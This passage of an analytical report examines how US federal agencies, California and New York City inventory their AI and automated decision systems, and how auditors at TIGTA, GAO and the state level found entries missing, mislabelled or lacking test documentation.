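Hurricane Score's retirement is easier to follow because its entry remains in the inventory. DHS did not explain the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the model had not helped ICE as the agency intended. ICE's résumé-screening tool lasted only a few months. It began scoring job applicants in January 2026, while pre-deployment testing and an impact assessment were still in progress.

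The revision improved the list. DHS filled in most of the risk management sections for its high-impact uses and raised the label on Answer Engine. In January, ICE had no finished impact assessment, monitoring protocol, fail-safe or appeal process for the Mobile Fortify app. By an update of June 12, it reported "sufficient monitoring protocols", according to EconoTimes. The entry includes no monitoring results or error rate, although 404 Media had documented the app misidentifying the same woman twice. ICE also says in the entry that it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP runs. Checking the claim about monitoring would therefore require documents from both agencies.

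Readers can make some of these comparisons themselves, because DHS has an online library of its inventories from 2022 to 2024, and Hendrix's article includes a tool for comparing the later ones. Rep. Grijalva's office (2024) had already asked in a letter to the government why DHS added, deleted and modified entries on its website in November 2023, after Just Futures Law and Mijente noticed the changes.

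### What law enforcement withholding does to the list

Much of the information DHS withholds is missing from entries it does publish. In the 2024 inventory, CBP gave the same statement for every deployed use labeled rights- or safety-impacting, except those with extra time to comply. CBP wrote that it had tested the system and dealt with the risks, but that the details "may be law enforcement sensitive". Just Security found that these entries made up a third of DHS's deployed rights- or safety-impacting uses.

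Some secrecy is reasonable. If CBP published the patterns that its passenger-screening model looks for, smugglers could avoid them. But the same statement covered CBP One, a public app for people seeking asylum at the border, and DHS had published an extensive account of the app's AI in a privacy assessment several months earlier. CBP seems to have applied the statement to these entries without considering what each one would reveal. The public most needs to know error rates and the results of bias tests, which would usually be of little use to smugglers.

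The inventory omits other uses entirely. The department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis is exempt because it belongs to the Intelligence Community. The office has developed AI tools, which may include some for analysing Americans' social media posts. DHS also decides for itself which of its other systems are too sensitive to publish.

These gaps make any single figure for completeness misleading. An agency has more reason to hide a tool for finding people than one for summarising documents, so a list could include 80% of a department's AI but a much smaller share of the AI it uses to investigate or detain people. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the public lacks the detail to assess the risks and effects of even the listed systems.

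In October 2026, a new DHS policy gave the department's Chief AI Officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including bans on particular uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). The department's directive can't override the law that requires an inventory. But an official who can exempt a tool from the high-impact label can now also waive the department's internal limits on how staff use it.

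## The Internal Revenue Service and the documents behind its entries

At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, auditors looked for the documents behind individual inventory entries, whereas outsiders reviewing Homeland Security mostly compared one list with another. The auditors were from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the independent office that audits the IRS. TIGTA issued *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

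TIGTA interviewed IRS program managers and data scientists about how they had checked the data used in high-impact AI, and compared their answers with the agency's impact assessments. Only one of five cases had documents describing how staff had tested the AI, as Bracken reported in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

Managers in the IRS's Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics unit told TIGTA they had checked the data and confirmed that they were good enough and suited each use. But in TIGTA's words, the managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing baseline procedures" for these checks. They acknowledged that better records would probably improve decisions about risk.

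The same unit produces the IRS's AI inventory. The Small Business Administration left its first fraud model out of its inventory because it had not asked the office that used the model. The IRS can't give that explanation for its missing records, because the managers who oversee its inventory also knew about the checks.

A tax enforcement model trained on past audits has data only on the returns that examiners chose to audit, so it may repeat their habits. OMB requires impact assessments to cover the data's quality and fitness for the AI's purpose. TIGTA warned that without written procedures for assessing the data, high-impact AI could produce inaccurate or biased results.

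If the five cases were the whole group, exactly 80% lacked testing documents. If TIGTA drew them at random from a much larger group, five are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the share without testing documents runs from about 28% to over 99%.

### How many AI uses the IRS has

The IRS's totals depend heavily on who is counting and what they include.

| Date | What the figure covers | Uses |
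|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Active projects, with another 38 planned | 30 |
| 2024 inventory | IRS uses | 49 |
| June 2025 | Active uses on the internal inventory | 126 |
| 2025 inventory | IRS uses that Treasury made public | 61 |

The first figure comes from TIGTA, the third from a March 2026 GAO report, and the other two from FedScoop. Cohn (2026) writes in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS had "hundreds of uses" by September 2026.

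Of the 126 active uses, GAO found that 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from public reporting. That leaves 61, the same number as in Treasury's public list several months later. More than half of the active uses the IRS had recorded were therefore not disclosed to the public. GAO (2026) also published a supplement with details of 57 uses from the internal inventory.

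Treasury's list grew from 54 uses to 129. By FedScoop's figures, the IRS added only 12 of the 75 extra uses, yet FedScoop credited it with much of the growth.

Treasury as a whole labelled only four of its AI uses high-impact in the public 2025 federal inventory, according to AI Analytics' count. FedScoop found that at least 16 of the IRS's 61 uses involved information technology, and only one of those 16 was labelled high-impact.

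TIGTA's five cases are hard to reconcile with that total. If all five were high-impact, as the audit's focus suggests, at least one was either missing from the public list or not labelled high-impact there. The IRS may have had good reason to withhold it, or may have added or relabelled it later, but a reader who relied on the public list would still have counted too few high-impact systems.

The IRS's own definition suggests that it should have several high-impact AI systems. Money quotes an IRS policy under which high-impact AI includes any that "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer will face an audit. This is broader than OMB's test, under which the AI's output must be a principal basis for the decision. A model that only suggests returns for an examiner to consider would meet the IRS's definition but might not meet OMB's.

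### From an entry to its documents

TIGTA checked the documents through a file review. The example below shows how one works for a model that helps choose tax returns for examination, because TIGTA had already audited the IRS's use of such models in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025). The details of the entry are invented, but the steps would be the same for any high-impact model.

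1. Take the entry. It describes a model that picks out returns for possible examination, gives a start date of March 2025, and labels the model high-impact. The office has answered "yes" to testing before deployment.
2. Take one safeguard and work out what must have happened. If the answer is true, somebody tested the model before March 2025, using the version that went into service and data similar to the returns it would handle.
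3. Ask for the test record. It should give the date, the version of the model, the data, the results and the names of the people who ran the test. For an impact assessment, the auditor would also look for the independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepted the risk.
4. Compare the dates. A test report from June 2025 cannot support a claim that the IRS tested the model before March. A report from 2024 may be out of date if the agency has since retrained the model.
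5. Compare the content. A test that measured only how much extra tax the model found would not show how often it selected people who had filed correctly.

The auditor then repeats the process for the other safeguards. For monitoring, the 2025 audit suggests that the file should contain examination results, because TIGTA recommended that the IRS use them to monitor and refine its models for classifying and selecting returns. If examiners check 1,000 returns that the model selected and change the tax due on 550, the other 450 were in effect false alarms. A rise in that number would be a reason to review the model.

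Examination results can show how often the model selects returns that have no errors, but examiners rarely look at the returns it passes over. To estimate how many errors the model misses, the IRS would also need to examine a random sample of those returns. Without that sample, an auditor could find extensive monitoring records that measure only how often the model selects returns wrongly.

Four of the five cases in the September audit had nothing to compare after the third step. The fifth had what TIGTA described as documents "outlining numerous processes and procedures used in testing". These are useful evidence of how staff did the work, but an auditor would also need the results to judge whether the model had passed.

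### Three meanings of "yes"

On a public list, a "yes" to testing could describe any of three situations:

| What happened | Answer on the list | What staff tell the auditor | What is in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff tested the model and kept a record | Yes | They tested it | A test record |
| Staff tested the model but kept no record | Yes | They tested it | Nothing |
| Nobody tested the model | Yes, if the office answers falsely | They tested it, if they repeat the false answer | Nothing |

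A file review can easily identify documented tests. It is much harder to tell an undocumented test from one that never took place. The IRS's four cases appear to be undocumented tests, but the evidence that they took place comes from interviews with the people responsible for them, which is another form of self-reporting. These accounts may well be true, since an interviewer can ask detailed questions that are not on a form, but they are weaker evidence than a dated record.

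To find out whether staff checked a model's data, an auditor can look for traces the work would probably have left, such as saved code, database queries or emails about problems they found. The auditor can also ask two analysts separately to describe the checks, or have someone run them again. If a new check finds serious faults that the original should have caught, the original was either done poorly or never done.

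The difference between an untested model and an undocumented test matters to taxpayers because an untested model may be making errors that nobody has looked for. A model with an undocumented test may work well, but the next team can't tell what the previous team tested or repeat the test after a change. The Small Business Administration lost track of its first AI list in much the same way.

Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that TIGTA, in another 2026 audit, found the IRS's data on chatbot performance unreliable. The agency therefore had limited ability to judge whether the chatbots were working. The chatbots would still pass an audit that checked only whether monitoring data existed.

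### The IRS's response

TIGTA recommended that the IRS adopt standard procedures for assessing data quality and document whether the data suit each use. IRS management agreed and said it had already made these changes. GAO's findings on the Department of Veterans Affairs' inventory give auditors reason to check such assurances. The simplest check at the IRS would be to reexamine the same five files.

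TIGTA also recommended that the IRS follow OMB's rules on managing the risks of high-impact AI. The agency agreed and gave November 2026 as the date for completing impact assessments of its deployed high-impact AI. This is a more serious admission than the missing test records. OMB's deadline for the safeguards was April 3, so at least some systems were still in use months later without a finished assessment. OMB's rules required the IRS to stop using those systems unless it had a waiver.

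The Department of Agriculture missed the same deadline. Its inspector general examined the department's 2024 inventory to check for adequate cybersecurity and governance controls, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The auditors concluded that the department had prioritized introducing AI over those controls, MeriTalk reported.

Agriculture's rules would make part of a file review easier. Every IT system at the department needs an authorisation to operate, which is a formal decision that it is safe enough to run. The department keeps its cybersecurity records in a central tracking system, so an auditor can look up an AI tool without relying on the office that runs it to find the documents. The inspector general recommended a process to ensure that AI has a risk assessment and an authorisation decision before joining the department's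 network.

### What changed after the 2024 evaluation

Two years earlier, TIGTA had trouble establishing which AI projects the IRS had. For *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), its evaluators received several project lists that did not match. The IRS had a process for tracking its AI, but reporting was inconsistent because the guidance kept changing and staff were still working out what it meant, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS's AI Work Hard to Track, Watchdog Says*.

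The guidance kept changing after that evaluation. In May 2024 the IRS had issued its first internal rules on AI, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Principles*, which included an inventory process and minimum safeguards. Less than ten months later it replaced them with the *Interim Policy for AI Governance* (2025), which suspended some of the requirements. OMB then issued its new government-wide memo in April 2025.

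In February 2026 the IRS published a fuller policy. It calls for central tracking of all AI uses and independent reviews of the high-impact ones. If an office decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, a senior official must review the decision and can override it. The policy also provides for measuring how well high-impact AI performs in use.

Changing rules may explain some of the gaps in the files, especially for models that staff tested in 2025, but they are a weaker explanation for gaps that remained in September 2026, seven months after the new policy. TIGTA attributed the lack of documentation to managers' priorities, and data scientists can save test results even while the rules are changing.

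The IRS has made more progress in listing its AI systems than in showing that they work. Evaluators in 2024 had conflicting lists, but by 2026 one unit was producing an inventory for the whole agency. However, in 2025 TIGTA found weaknesses in how the IRS evaluated its examination models, and in 2026 it found weaknesses in the agency's chatbot data and in its testing records.

### AI that has no entry

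In its March 2026 report, GAO found that the IRS's inventory omitted tools the agency uses to build criminal cases. An auditor who chose entries from that inventory would not have asked for those tools' test records, even though an error in a criminal investigation can do more harm than one in a chatbot.

TIGTA's 2024 evaluation recommended that the IRS search its network traffic logs for visits to outside generative AI services and then block further access. TIGTA was concerned about unauthorised use, but the same logs could help the staff who compile the inventory find some unlisted AI. If employees in one office visit a chatbot every day and the office has listed no AI, the inventory staff should ask what they use it for.

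Auditors probably would not have found the criminal investigation tools in traffic logs if the tools ran on the IRS's own computers. They would have had to ask investigators directly or search the agency's software and contracts.

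## Borrowed facial recognition and military AI: systems outside the lists

For *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), GAO asked 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers what facial recognition they used. Most of the agencies whose investigators borrowed the technology from outside the federal government did not track which systems their staff used. These agencies included the IRS's criminal investigation division, and years later GAO found investigators' tools missing from the IRS inventory.

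Facial recognition software turns a photo of an unknown person into a mathematical template, compares it with templates from a database and returns possible matches. An officer can run the search on a system that somebody else owns, so an agency can use the technology without buying it. The survey predated federal AI inventories, but it tested whether agencies could provide the kind of information an inventory requires.

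### A survey of 42 agencies

GAO's questionnaire asked whether each agency had owned a facial recognition system at any time from January 2015 to March 2020. For systems borrowed from others, it covered only the last two years of that period. Borrowing could mean logging in to another organisation's system or asking its owner to run a search. When GAO tested the questions, some agencies warned that they did not track borrowed systems and could not guarantee their answers. Some staff had to answer from memory, so GAO shortened the period for these systems.

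| What the agency reported | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Owned a system but borrowed none | 3 |
| Borrowed a system but owned none | 12 |
| Did both | 5 |
| Did neither | 22 |

A list of owned systems would therefore have missed 12 of the 20 agencies that used or owned the technology. It would also have included many systems that nobody was using, since only four of the 19 systems that agencies reported owning or buying were in operation at the end of March 2020.

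The total of 20 may be too low. GAO requested further information from agencies that reported owning or using facial recognition, so it could have missed an agency that wrongly answered no to both questions.

### More than 1,000 searches

Fourteen agencies used facial recognition systems from outside the federal government and also used the technology in criminal investigations. GAO asked how they tracked the outside systems, and 13 lacked complete, up-to-date information. Officials at one agency, which GAO's report does not name, first said employees used no such systems. The agency then polled its staff and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. If all those searches took place in the survey's two-year period, staff were running about ten a week.

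The officials may have believed their first answer. Headquarters can list what it buys, because a purchase leaves a contract and often a security or privacy review. An employee can borrow a system without creating any of these records:

- Ten agencies had used commercial services on free trials. The Postal Inspection Service had one with the company Vigilant Solutions for about ten months in 2017.
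- Fourteen agencies used systems belonging to state, local, tribal or territorial bodies. An officer may only have to send a photo to a state analyst, who runs the search on the state's computers.
- The Park Police asked a state agency to help identify a dead person found in a park, and the state agency ran the search on its own free trial with a private company.

In the Park Police case, even a complete list of the systems federal officers logged in to would have omitted the company's software. Comparing an inventory with contracts would not help either, because some agencies had used the commercial services only on trial, without signing a contract. Asking staff can find borrowed tools, as the poll did, but it depends on their memories. Another of the 13 agencies polled its field staff and told GAO that it could not ensure the answers were complete. An auditor could also ask the systems'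 owners for their search logs, if they kept any.

Some agencies did not think tracking was their job. The IRS division said it did not track the systems because it did not own them, and the Postal Inspection Service said the owners were responsible for governing their use. The owner is better placed to maintain the software, but the federal agency decides whose photo to submit and what to do about a match. GAO warned that an inaccurate system could flag innocent people as investigative leads, and that an agency cannot assess this risk without knowing which systems its employees use.

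Of the 14 agencies, only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a tracking mechanism, which it was still putting in place. It planned to keep a list of approved technologies and to use log-in sheets that supervisors could check. Even so, ICE officers later used the face-matching app Mobile Fortify for months before it appeared in the public inventory.

### What the 13 agencies changed

GAO recommended that each of the 13 agencies track its employees' use of non-federal systems and then assess the risks. By March 2026, according to GAO, 11 had a tracking mechanism.

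| Status in March 2026 | Tracking | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 11 | 6 |
| Partly done | 2 | 0 |
| Not done | 0 | 3 |
| Dropped because the agency no longer used such systems | 0 | 4 |

The Postal Inspection Service, which had said tracking was the owner's job, was the first to finish, in October 2021. The State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security took until August 2025. Only the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives have not finished. The Justice Department told its components in December 2023 to track their use of facial recognition, but then put its final policy on hold, and both agencies are waiting for it.

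The agencies track outside facial recognition systems in different ways. Each time postal inspectors use one, they must record the system's name, the date, their own name and the case number. The Secret Service added similar fields to the software its staff use to record investigations. The Marshals Service instead tracks requests for permission to use a system. The FBI requires staff to coordinate purchases of facial recognition with one branch, which tracks and evaluates the systems.

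A log tied to a case is probably the best of these for finding borrowed tools. A supervisor who sees that a suspect's name came from a face match can check whether the investigator logged the search. A record of permissions leaves out anyone who did not ask, and a rule about purchases may not cover free trials.

GAO closed the 11 recommendations mainly because agencies had adopted new policies, instructions and software, and did not report testing whether officers followed them. For example, it accepted Diplomatic Security's policy as a tracking mechanism but is still monitoring whether it will capture facial recognition systems. The Capitol Police's mechanism had recorded no use of outside systems by August 2024. Officials said the force no longer used them, but the log would also be empty if officers had failed to fill it in.

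### Public chatbots

Staff can use a public chatbot, like a free trial of facial recognition, with a web browser and an email address. No federal audit appears to have measured this use the way GAO measured borrowed facial recognition. For its 2025 report on generative AI, GAO selected 12 agencies that had already publicly reported using the technology, a sensible way to study known uses but not to find hidden ones.

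The facial recognition survey suggests that an agency's first answer about chatbots would understate their use, but it cannot show by how much. Chatbots may be harder to track in one respect, because an employee may ask one to reword a letter and keep no record, whereas a face search usually belongs to an investigation with a case number. But if the employee uses a work computer, the agency's network logs may show the visit, as TIGTA's evaluators pointed out to the IRS. Those logs would not show a face search that a state analyst ran for a federal officer, or chatbot use on an employee's own phone.

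An agency can also give its staff an approved chatbot so they have less reason to use others. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than two-fifths of the department's workers, according to TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*. That figure covers only the approved tool, and some of those workers may still use unapproved ones.

### The Pentagon's list of 685 projects

The Department of Defense is exempt from the civilian inventory, and OMB did not require it to certify its use of everyday AI tools in 2025. However, it keeps an internal inventory. In December 2020 Congress directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office, to give the congressional defense committees a list of all the department's AI activities within 120 days. The center delivered a list of 685 activities in April 2021.

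Unlike most civilian agencies, the center drew partly on budget documents that computers could read. GAO published a breakdown in February 2022:

| Part of the department | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Total | 602 | 83 | 685 |

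This method found projects that an earlier form of reporting had missed. Only 135 of the 685 projects were in the department's information technology budget for 2021, according to GAO's March 2022 audit. The rules for that budget let military organisations leave out spending embedded in weapon systems because it is hard to identify separately.

But the new list also had large gaps. It left out all classified AI and all AI the department pays for from its operations and maintenance budget, which covers running costs. The center said it left both out because computers could not read those budget documents. Officials expected to find more AI in the operations budget but could not estimate how much.

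As a result, 88% of the entries came from research and development accounts. The list could omit an AI service that a unit used every day but paid for from its operating budget, and include a research project that was never used outside the laboratory. Civilian inventories, which exclude most research, have nearly the opposite bias.

The budget papers also often did not show whether a project's AI was for fighting or for logistics, or how much of the project's cost went to AI. The department therefore could not tell Congress how much it was spending on AI in total or what all the projects were for.

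GAO surveyed 39 organisations with a role in the department's AI and found no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it. It recommended a full plan for completing the inventory, with requirements and milestones. The department agreed. GAO closed the recommendation after the department gave OMB a plan that met it, so the closure doesn't show that the inventory is complete.

### The 378 uses and ten examples

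In October 2026 GAO published another audit, on how the department applies its principles for safe and trustworthy AI. Officials at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the Joint AI Center, told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. They were still seeking information and said the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

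The first list counted projects and budget lines, while the second counts particular uses, so the drop from 685 to 378 does not mean that the military now has less AI. The 378 uses are also fewer than the 425 that NASA listed in 2025. Because the military is far larger than NASA, this supports the officials' view that the military's count is too low, although NASA's list includes many research projects.

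GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), they were the five military services other than the Coast Guard, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that at least three of the ten uses involved weapons, either for recognising targets or for countering camouflage.

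EconoTimes summarised the answers, which were mixed. Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

Some of the gaps had practical causes. The Marine Corps said that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models, Bot Mutiny reported. The central office had also filled only three of its ten positions for responsible AI by February 2026, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

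The ten uses make up less than 3% of the 378, and GAO warned that they do not represent the rest. The answers were also self-reported, but the negative ones are fairly convincing, because officials had little to gain by telling an auditor that they had not identified a weapon's risks.

### What Congress can see

The department publicly defends keeping its list private mainly on legal grounds. In its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), CDAO cited the exemption Congress granted. It added that the department was committed to transparency and was identifying AI that might affect rights or safety so that it could apply OMB's safeguards.

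There is a good security reason to keep some of the list secret, since an enemy who knew which sensors used AI to recognise targets could look for ways to fool them. But the department has also withheld information that seems much less dangerous. It judged the methods behind the 2021 inventory too sensitive to publish, along with its definitions of the list's three categories of AI. GAO had to omit these from its public report, so readers can't tell exactly what the 685 entries have in common. The categories followed a recommendation from the National Security Commission on AI, whose final report came out a month before the inventory.

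Congress can see more than the public can. The defense committees received the 2021 inventory, while the public got totals and a description of the inventory's gaps. GAO also wrote fuller, restricted versions of its audit and of the facial recognition survey. The survey's public version omits some of the systems that agencies owned and how extensively agencies used two commercial services, Vigilant Solutions and Clearview AI.

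In 2021, even the committees' list left out classified projects, so it gave them an incomplete picture of the AI that is hardest for anyone else to check. The public learned the figure of 378 military AI uses from an audit Congress had requested, because OMB no longer asks for a published total.

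## California and New York City: what a narrow definition leaves out

Congress exempted the Pentagon from publishing its list of AI systems. Most California state agencies have no such exemption, but in 2024 every agency that answered the state's first survey reported no high-risk systems. New York City has published a list every year since 2020, and state auditors have twice found it incomplete.

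### How California collected its answers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 302 in October 2023. It requires the California Department of Technology to make a "comprehensive inventory" of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, or have proposed to. The department must report to the Legislature every year until 2029. The law covers state departments and the California State University, but not the University of California, the courts, most boards or local governments.

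California's law defines an automated decision system as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. A system is high-risk if the decisions it assists or replaces have "a legal or similarly significant effect" in areas such as housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. As written, this is broader than the federal "principal basis" test.

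The California Department of Technology emailed instructions to the technology chiefs of 204 agencies and sent them weekly reminders. According to its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 agencies (97%) replied, and none declared a high-risk system. The high response rate does not show that the agencies searched for systems.

Each agency also had to decide what the law meant. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises agencies that need help interpreting the law to contact their own lawyers. Its three examples of high-risk systems are all clear cases, such as software that recommends approving or denying benefits. It gives no example of a system that falls just outside the definition.

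Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research surveillance and privacy, requested the data behind the report. According to their CalMatters commentary, *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), the state sent them one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency. The spreadsheet did not show which systems an agency had considered or why it had ruled them out.

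### Testing the "none"

The news site CalMatters (2025) compared the state's answer with systems already known to the public. The corrections department scores the vast majority of prisoners on their risk of reoffending, partly to decide what help they need. One of its tools, COMPAS, has faced reports of racial bias.

The other example was a fraud detection system at the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. Between Christmas and New Year in 2020, the department paused benefits for 1.1 million people after AI tools from Thomson Reuters scored claims for fraud. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims (55%) were legitimate. A follow-up article, KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), gives 600,000 as the number of people whose benefits were paused, but the earlier article's more detailed figures suggest that 600,000 is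 the number of legitimate claims.

The prison scores are better evidence than the benefits pause that the "none" was wrong, because the survey asked about systems that agencies had used within the past year, and the pause was more than three years old by then. The employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the tool, saying the information could help criminals.

CalMatters also found a contradiction in the state's records. Legislative staff had estimated that a proposed law requiring agencies to assess similar systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but agencies would have had nothing to assess if they had no such systems. This is weaker evidence because the estimates may have included systems that agencies planned to buy later, as the state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, suggested.

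Porat's main defence was that agencies are responsible for interpreting the law and reporting their systems. "I only know what they report back up to us," he told CalMatters. He added that his department does not know whether or how an agency uses a product, even one it has a contract for. That explains why the technology department published a wrong total. But a contract for a fraud-scoring product was a good reason to ask the employment department about its answer of "no".

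### One risk score, clause by clause

The California Static Risk Assessment is one of the prison tools missing from the first inventory. It predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release on parole. The details in this table come from the second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026).

| Part of the definition | The risk assessment | Does it fit? |
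|---|---|---|
| Derived from statistics, machine learning, data analytics or AI | Calculates risk from factors such as age, gender and criminal record | Yes |
| Not just a database or other compilation of data | Uses records to make a prediction | Yes |
| Simplified output | A score from 1 (low) to 5 (high risk of violence) | Yes |
| Materially affects people | A 5 bars a prisoner from two community re-entry programs | Yes |
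| Assists or replaces human discretion | Helps set priority for classes; a 5 also leads to "High Control" parole supervision | Depends on the reading |
| Legal or similarly significant effect | Affects education and criminal justice, which the law names | Yes |

An agency that wanted to leave the tool out could argue that the score only informs a decision that staff make, such as who gets a place in a class first. But a tool that informs a decision assists it in the ordinary sense of the word. If the law covered only tools that make the decision, the word "assist" would be unnecessary.

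The second argument applies when a score of 5 automatically keeps someone out of a program. The agency could say that staff have no discretion in such cases, so the tool neither assists nor replaces a discretionary decision. This argument fits the wording better, but it would exempt the systems that leave people the least room for judgment, which the word "replace" seems intended to cover. The corrections department also says that one benefit of the tool is less human bias in classifying risk, which suggests that the score replaced a judgment staff would otherwise have made.

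Together, the two arguments would exclude almost every tool, either because it leaves staff some discretion and so merely informs them, or because it leaves them none and so has no discretion to replace. Neither inventory explains why the corrections department first answered "no", so the department may have had another reason or may not have considered the tool.

### The 2026 correction

In June 2026 the technology department published its second inventory. It had surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before mainly because it now counted the California State University as one agency instead of 24. Four agencies declared high-risk systems, and three of them had six systems in use:

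- The corrections department listed COMPAS, the static risk assessment, and a parole system that recommends penalties for violations and whether to end someone's parole.
- The California State University listed Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in remote exams, and a Turnitin tool that estimates whether AI wrote a student's work.
- The employment department listed the Thomson Reuters fraud tool, which sorts claims into high, medium and low risk.

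The agencies had used some of these systems for years. According to KPBS, the corrections department had been using COMPAS for at least a decade. So when the first inventory listed no high-risk systems, it left out at least one that the state later judged to be high-risk.

Both reports quote the same definition, but agencies gave different answers, so the wording of the law cannot fully explain the first result. KPBS reported that the technology department attributed the change to a more thorough evaluation, including meetings with agencies. But the department's report describes meetings only with agencies that had declared a high-risk system. The department could use those meetings to confirm or remove an entry, but not to find a system at an agency that had answered "no". News coverage of the first report may have done more to change the answers.

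Six agencies withdrew seven systems after reconsidering them. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. One system was a cybersecurity product, one analysed legislative bills, and one was a camera system with its automated features switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge. The department said the system only compiles data, which would exempt it, but the name suggests that it does more.

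The review also introduced tests that are not in the law. The technology department asked whether agencies used a simple output for "immediate decision making" or a more complex one as part of a fuller review. The law does not require a decision to be immediate. The state transportation department wrote that one of its traffic tools did not "substantially assist" human decisions, although the law says only "assist". The extra word probably made no difference for a tool used in traffic research, but it could lead an agency to leave out a fraud score that staff review before they act.

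Copeland and Glaberson identify two systems that are still missing. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other predicts the health risks of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for people with low incomes. Both appear to affect health care, one of the areas the law names. The state has published no reason for either omission. If the first system only applies fixed rules, the state might argue that it is not an automated decision system. The cannabis regulator, by contrast, listed a tool, still in development, that checks whether packaging might appeal to children.

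The inventory also omits the state's generative AI pilots, such as Poppy, an assistant that helps employees draft documents. Many of these pilots probably fall outside the definition, since a draft is not a score or recommendation about a person. Newsom ordered a separate list of high-risk generative AI in 2023, but the technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, calling disclosure a security risk.

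Even so, the second inventory contains useful information. In 2025 the employment department refused to confirm that it still used the fraud tool. A year later, the department named the product in its entry and disclosed that the tool uses criminal records and phone locations. The department says it monitors false positives but gives no rate, so readers cannot tell whether the tool has improved since 2020. The entry for the static risk assessment shows that the corrections department cannot change an automated score, and that a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

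The Legislature has not yet closed these gaps. A bill to extend the annual reports until 2032, described in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 719* (2025), passed the state Senate in January 2026. Another bill, which would have stopped state employees from relying solely on an automated system for a decision, died in May. Copeland and Glaberson point out that the 2023 law has no process for verifying an agency's answer and no penalty for a wrong one.

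### New York City's annual reports

New York City began reporting on its algorithmic tools under Executive Order 50, which Mayor Bill de Blasio issued in 2019. The order created a position for an official to manage the tools and publish a directory of them. For the first two years, the directory covered only "high-priority" tools, meaning those that used AI or machine learning or handled personal information.

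Local Law 35 of 2022 dropped that filter. Agencies must report every algorithmic tool they used at least once during the year, according to the text published by intro.nyc. Under the city technology office's test, a tool must analyse data with AI or a similar method, make or assist decisions, and materially affect the public.

| Year | Tools | Agencies with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 9 |
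| 2021 | 21 | 11 |
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

The first two rows come from the NYC Mayor's Office of Operations' *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting* and the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*. The rest come from the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Some of the growth comes from including more offices. In October 2024 the city said it had recently added 24 offices to the process, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024).

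Agencies differ widely in what they list. The Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment reported Zoom's automatic captions, and the emergency management office reported using Microsoft Copilot to simplify safety advice. The police department listed three tools in each of 2020, 2021 and 2025, while the city's total grew more than fivefold. Its 2025 entries are face recognition, gunshot detection and software that looks for patterns in crimes, the newest of which dates from 2016. An auditor should check the department's contracts to see whether it has adopted any other qualifying tool in the nine years since.

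The entries also vary in detail. The Administration for Children's Services explains that one model helps it choose about 3,000 of 50,000 child protection investigations each year for extra review. It gives the size of the training and test data and notes that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. The police entry on face recognition describes the training data as the vendor's property and omits how often officers use the tool. City officials told the council in 2024 that contracts and other obligations may cause differences between agencies, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's role in standardizing Local Law 35 responses* (2024).

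### The State Comptroller's audits

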